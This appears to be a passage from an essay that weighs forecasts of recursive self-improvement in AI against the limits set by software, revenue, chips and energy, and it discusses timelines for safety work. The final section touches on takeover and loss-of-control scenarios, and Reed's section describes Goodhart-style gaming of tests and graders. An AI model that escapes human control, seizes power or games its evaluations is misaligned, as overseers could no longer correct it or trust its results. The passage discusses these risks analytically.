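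How far a spurt goes depends on how much of the process AI can improve. If it could improve 99% of the computation instead of half, the overall gain could approach 100-fold, which is about four years of algorithmic progress at the usual rate of threefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest boosts where results are easy to check, such as in making finished models run faster, and smaller ones in the design of new architectures. A spurt could resume if AI learned to improve the remaining parts, so a series of spurts could improve AI greatly even though no single one sustains itself. Early on, a spurt would look the same as a runaway, and the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic could be the start of either.

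### Revenue, chips and data

Naam's estimate leaves out the loop in which better AI earns money that pays for more chips. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, explains why this loop might be strong. Twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of a model and so earn almost twice as much. They also allow twice as much training, which makes each copy more useful. In recent years the leading AI companies' computing power has grown three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold.

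Cunningham and colleagues add such loops to their model and find that, for the whole system to sustain its own acceleration, three contributions must add up to more than 1: the software loop, the extra training computation and data bought with revenue, and the extra research chips bought with revenue. A company could in principle keep accelerating without better algorithms, just by selling its models and buying larger training runs.

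The following estimate is an illustration and leaves out data. It uses the figures from the earlier calibration, with a capability response of 6.5, a return to research of 1 and chips making up two-thirds of research costs. If y is the proportional rise in revenue from one more ECI point, the condition is:

> software loop + 6.5y + (⅔ × 6.5y) > 1

If the software loop is at Naam's 0.1 to 0.2, each additional ECI point would have to raise revenue by about 7 to 8% for the wider loop to reach the threshold. At the economists' own figure of 0.59, about 4% would be enough. Revenue grew four- to fivefold a year while models gained about 15 points a year, which works out to roughly 10% per point. Taken at face value, this puts the wider loop above the threshold even if Naam is right about software.

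However, much of that revenue would probably have come without better models, as more people and companies learned to use existing ones. If better models account for only half of the growth, they raise revenue by about 5% per point, which is too little on Naam's figures but enough on the economists'. The calculation also assumes that companies can keep buying more chips at the same price, which the limits could prevent.

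Electricity is one such limit. AI data centers use about 1% of the world's electricity, according to 80,000 Hours. If their use doubled every year, they would need 64% of today's supply after six years and more than all of it after seven. Patel himself once emphasized this limit, predicting in a July 2025 interview (Limitless, *Dwarkesh Patel*) that by 2030 at the latest there would not be enough energy to keep increasing training computation fourfold a year.

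Capital also runs out. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue that grew 4.5-fold a year would take in about $1 trillion after two years and $20 trillion after four, or roughly two-thirds of the output of the US economy. Growth has to slow well before that unless AI makes the economy much larger. Cheaper chips would still allow progress toward superintelligence after that, but very slowly. Chips get 30 to 40% cheaper each year, so a training run that nobody can afford today would cost about a twentieth as much in ten years.

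Building things also takes time. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops. In the first, AI improves AI software; in the second, it designs better chips; and in the third, AI and robots manufacture more chips. The third loop has the longest delays because it needs new factories. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, a newsletter essay, adds that people and physical processes will slow the automation of the economy even if the models improve quickly.

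Epoch AI's GATE model simulates economic growth from the point when AI can do 10% of economically important tasks, assuming that companies reinvest in hardware. On its default settings, world output doubles within five years and is growing by 20% a year by then. After 15 years, output is 30 times its starting level. 80,000 Hours thinks the evidence for the chip loop is stronger than the evidence for the software loop, and gives 5 to 20 years for a transformation driven mainly by hardware and robots. Naam's two essays don't rule that out. His estimate concerns whether superintelligence could arrive suddenly from software alone, and a wider loop could still bring it by the 2040s.

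### Patel's case for 2030

Patel expects superintelligence to come much sooner, and through software. Earlier in 2026 he would have said it was most of a decade away. By November he thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within a couple of months.

Much of Patel's case rests on mathematics. In 2023, language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later they solved a Millennium Prize problem. Patel thinks they improved because mathematical answers can be checked, which lets models practice on problems thousands of times. He thinks AI research offers the same kind of practice, and that AI's weaknesses matter less there. Ord has objected that there is little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved the prize problem without that ability. He argues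 that working through a long list of well-defined problems is far more useful to AI companies than to mathematicians, because the companies only want to know whether a new method works, while mathematicians mainly want to understand their subject.

Patel's counterexample to Naam's argument about breakthroughs is the Transformer, which Anthropic counts among the rare "eureka" moments. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes that people could have invented it two years earlier, since many had already seen the value of attention, its central mechanism. If breakthroughs are mostly new combinations of known ideas, then AI systems that know every subfield and never tire should be good at finding them. But the example benefits from hindsight. Researchers in 2015 could have combined known ideas in thousands of ways, and finding the one that mattered would have taken many experiments.

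The analogy with mathematics is a good reason to expect automated AI research, which Naam already grants, but it is weaker support for what Patel says would happen next. A burst of new proofs shows that many problems were within reach of a new kind of solver, but not how hard the remaining ones are, so it leaves open how much progress automated AI researchers would make.

Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects automated research to fit about six years of progress, as much as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, into a single year. Larger training runs and better algorithms both contributed to those six years of progress. In a single year, training computation would grow only by its usual four- to fivefold, so algorithms would have to make up the rest. Since algorithms usually improve threefold a year, they would need to make nearly 13 years of progress in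 that one year.

The Jones model shows what such a burst would require. The table gives the gain in algorithmic efficiency in the year after automation, with the equivalent in years of normal progress in brackets. It assumes that automation multiplies total research effort all at once and that λ and β are both 0.5.

| Jump in total research effort | Loop strength 0.15 | Loop strength 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
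| 10-fold | 8-fold (1.9 years) | 12-fold (2.3 years) |
| 1,000-fold | 660-fold (5.9 years) | 8,800-fold (8.3 years) |

The size of the initial jump matters much more here than the strength of the loop, so someone could accept Naam's estimate in full and still expect a large burst after automation. But none of the four cases comes close to 13 years, and a 1,000-fold jump in total effort is hard to achieve. If labor makes up a third of research costs and the supply of chips is fixed, 1,000 times as many researchers raise total effort only about tenfold. The case against Patel's burst therefore depends mostly on how much experiments hold research back.

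The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas offer some further evidence of diminishing returns. According to Smith, they accept that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. Using their own model, they conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

Patel's date could still be right with a much smaller burst of progress. 80,000 Hours reports Tom Davidson's estimate that automated research would most likely fit three years of AI progress into one, and possibly as many as ten. If automation arrived at the start of 2028 and tripled the pace, the six years of progress would be complete by the end of 2029.

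### Whether better AI research makes AI good at everything else

All of this assumes that AI built by automated researchers would be good at more than research. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that it would not be, at least not quickly. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Reed thinks an AI that improved itself inside a data center would keep getting better at its tests without getting much better at running a company or designing a drone.

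Reed starts from the premise that getting good at most things takes practice. AI companies now give their models much of that practice through reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks with a score attached. Mechanize, which supplies these environments, describes an engineer spending a week on each one to fix a single failure that someone had noticed in a leading model. Reed sees little sign that skills learned this way carry over to other work.

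He argues that the material for practice doesn't exist for most jobs. Programmers left an enormous record of their work on the internet, but negotiators and executives left mostly descriptions and advice. Learning from those is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Reed suggests imagining how good AI would be at coding if there had never been an internet. He thinks AI is in that position for most other tasks, and that a more efficient learner wouldn't help because it would have nothing to learn from.

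Reed thinks simulations don't solve the problem, because someone has to know whether the simulated success is real. Even in software, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on one popular benchmark. He also makes a more speculative argument, taken from the economist Friedrich Hayek, that some information, such as what millions of customers will want, doesn't exist until they choose, so no simulator can contain it in advance.

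Reed's argument doesn't depend on Naam's, because the self-improvement loop could be ten times as strong as Naam thinks and still produce a system that is superhuman only at AI research and similar work. Lambert (2026), who works in AI, takes a similar view in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*. He expects models to be superhuman within a few years at the engineering that large computing clusters require. That would make experiments far easier, but he doesn't think it would change the nature of the models.

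Patel used to stress wide deployment himself, and Reed cites him as an ally. Patel now answers that GPT-6 is also narrow, since it can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos, yet it does almost everything better than GPT-3. General methods tend to spread beyond the tasks that inspired them. Researchers invented the Transformer for translation and developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programs, and both proved useful much more widely.

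Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, also compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and generate synthetic text. This work takes no expertise outside machine learning, and Patel expects AI to be able to do it, so the finding supports Reed less than it first seems to.

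The study answers only part of Reed's objection. It covers text that already existed or that a model could write, so it can't show that filtering will produce a record of how to close a deal. Patel's better reply is that AI researchers could aim for a system that learns quickly on the job, and measure progress by how fast it masters a video game it has never seen. Reed doubts that anyone could develop such a learner without a realistic variety of problems to test it on. It isn't known whether games and puzzles are varied enough. Researchers could test this by training a model only on tasks that a computer can score, then timing how fast it learns an unfamiliar office job.

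AI companies can buy the missing practice without waiting for the answer. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, a LessWrong post by invertedpassion (2026), describes a data industry already worth $10 billion a year. Its suppliers divide the economy into ever smaller specialties, such as cross-border leveraged buyouts, and hire an expert in each to design realistic tasks and a way of scoring them. AI companies buy thousands of these environments, and AI agents increasingly help build them. This makes Reed's bottleneck partly a matter of money, which makes the revenue loop relevant again. Buying practice this way would also produce uneven abilities, strong wherever someone has paid for the practice, and would take longer than Patel's single year.

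### How much the speed matters

Almost every discussion of AI safety Smith comes across in San Francisco is about whether RSI is near and whether to slow down or pause AI development to prevent an explosion. In his essay of 20 November, he writes that he has grown increasingly skeptical that this is the right discussion to have.

Anthropic's recent record supports his earlier view that steady progress could be enough. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, a gap of 16 ECI points, coding agents went from providing no clear benefit to writing most of the company's code. Even at the old pace of 15 points a year, models would gain nearly four times that many points by the end of 2030. At the recent pace of 29 points a year on Anthropic's own index, if its points are comparable, they would reach the same level in early 2029, about two years sooner.

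The philosopher Dan Williams, who considers himself broadly sympathetic to AI skeptics, argues in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that their best arguments show at most that self-improvement will be slower and superintelligence more uneven than enthusiasts expect, not that AI is heading in a different direction. Naam's essays fit this description well.

One weakness in Smith's position follows from Naam's own argument. As costs rise, companies can keep progress steady only if money, chips or help from AI itself grow fast enough. A slump in investment could delay the AI expected in 2040 by many years.

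The more common objection is that speed determines how much time people have to prepare. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) estimates the chance of superintelligence in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and says he has seen no plan that would make it likely to go well if it came that soon. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. Christiano wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until their security and alignment methods are ready, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. A safety method that takes three years to develop would arrive too late for an explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, but in time for a transformation lasting 5 to 20 years.

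The route to superintelligence matters as well as the date. 80,000 Hours associates a fast software takeoff with a sudden loss of control, or with one company gaining enormous power while the rest of the world looks much as it does now. A slower takeoff brings the risk that people gradually lose influence to AI, possibly in a world with more conflict and far more robots. Reed thinks governments may be paying too much attention to what AI companies do internally, because dangerous abilities would emerge through use in the wider economy, where more people could anticipate them. If Patel is right, governments have good reason to monitor the companies' internal systems.

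The disagreement matters less for some decisions than it might seem. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) features Ege Erdil, who gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that surpasses every human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, who puts it above 50%. They agreed that even a 20% chance calls for a serious plan. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so his plan would also have to work if the explosion never happened.
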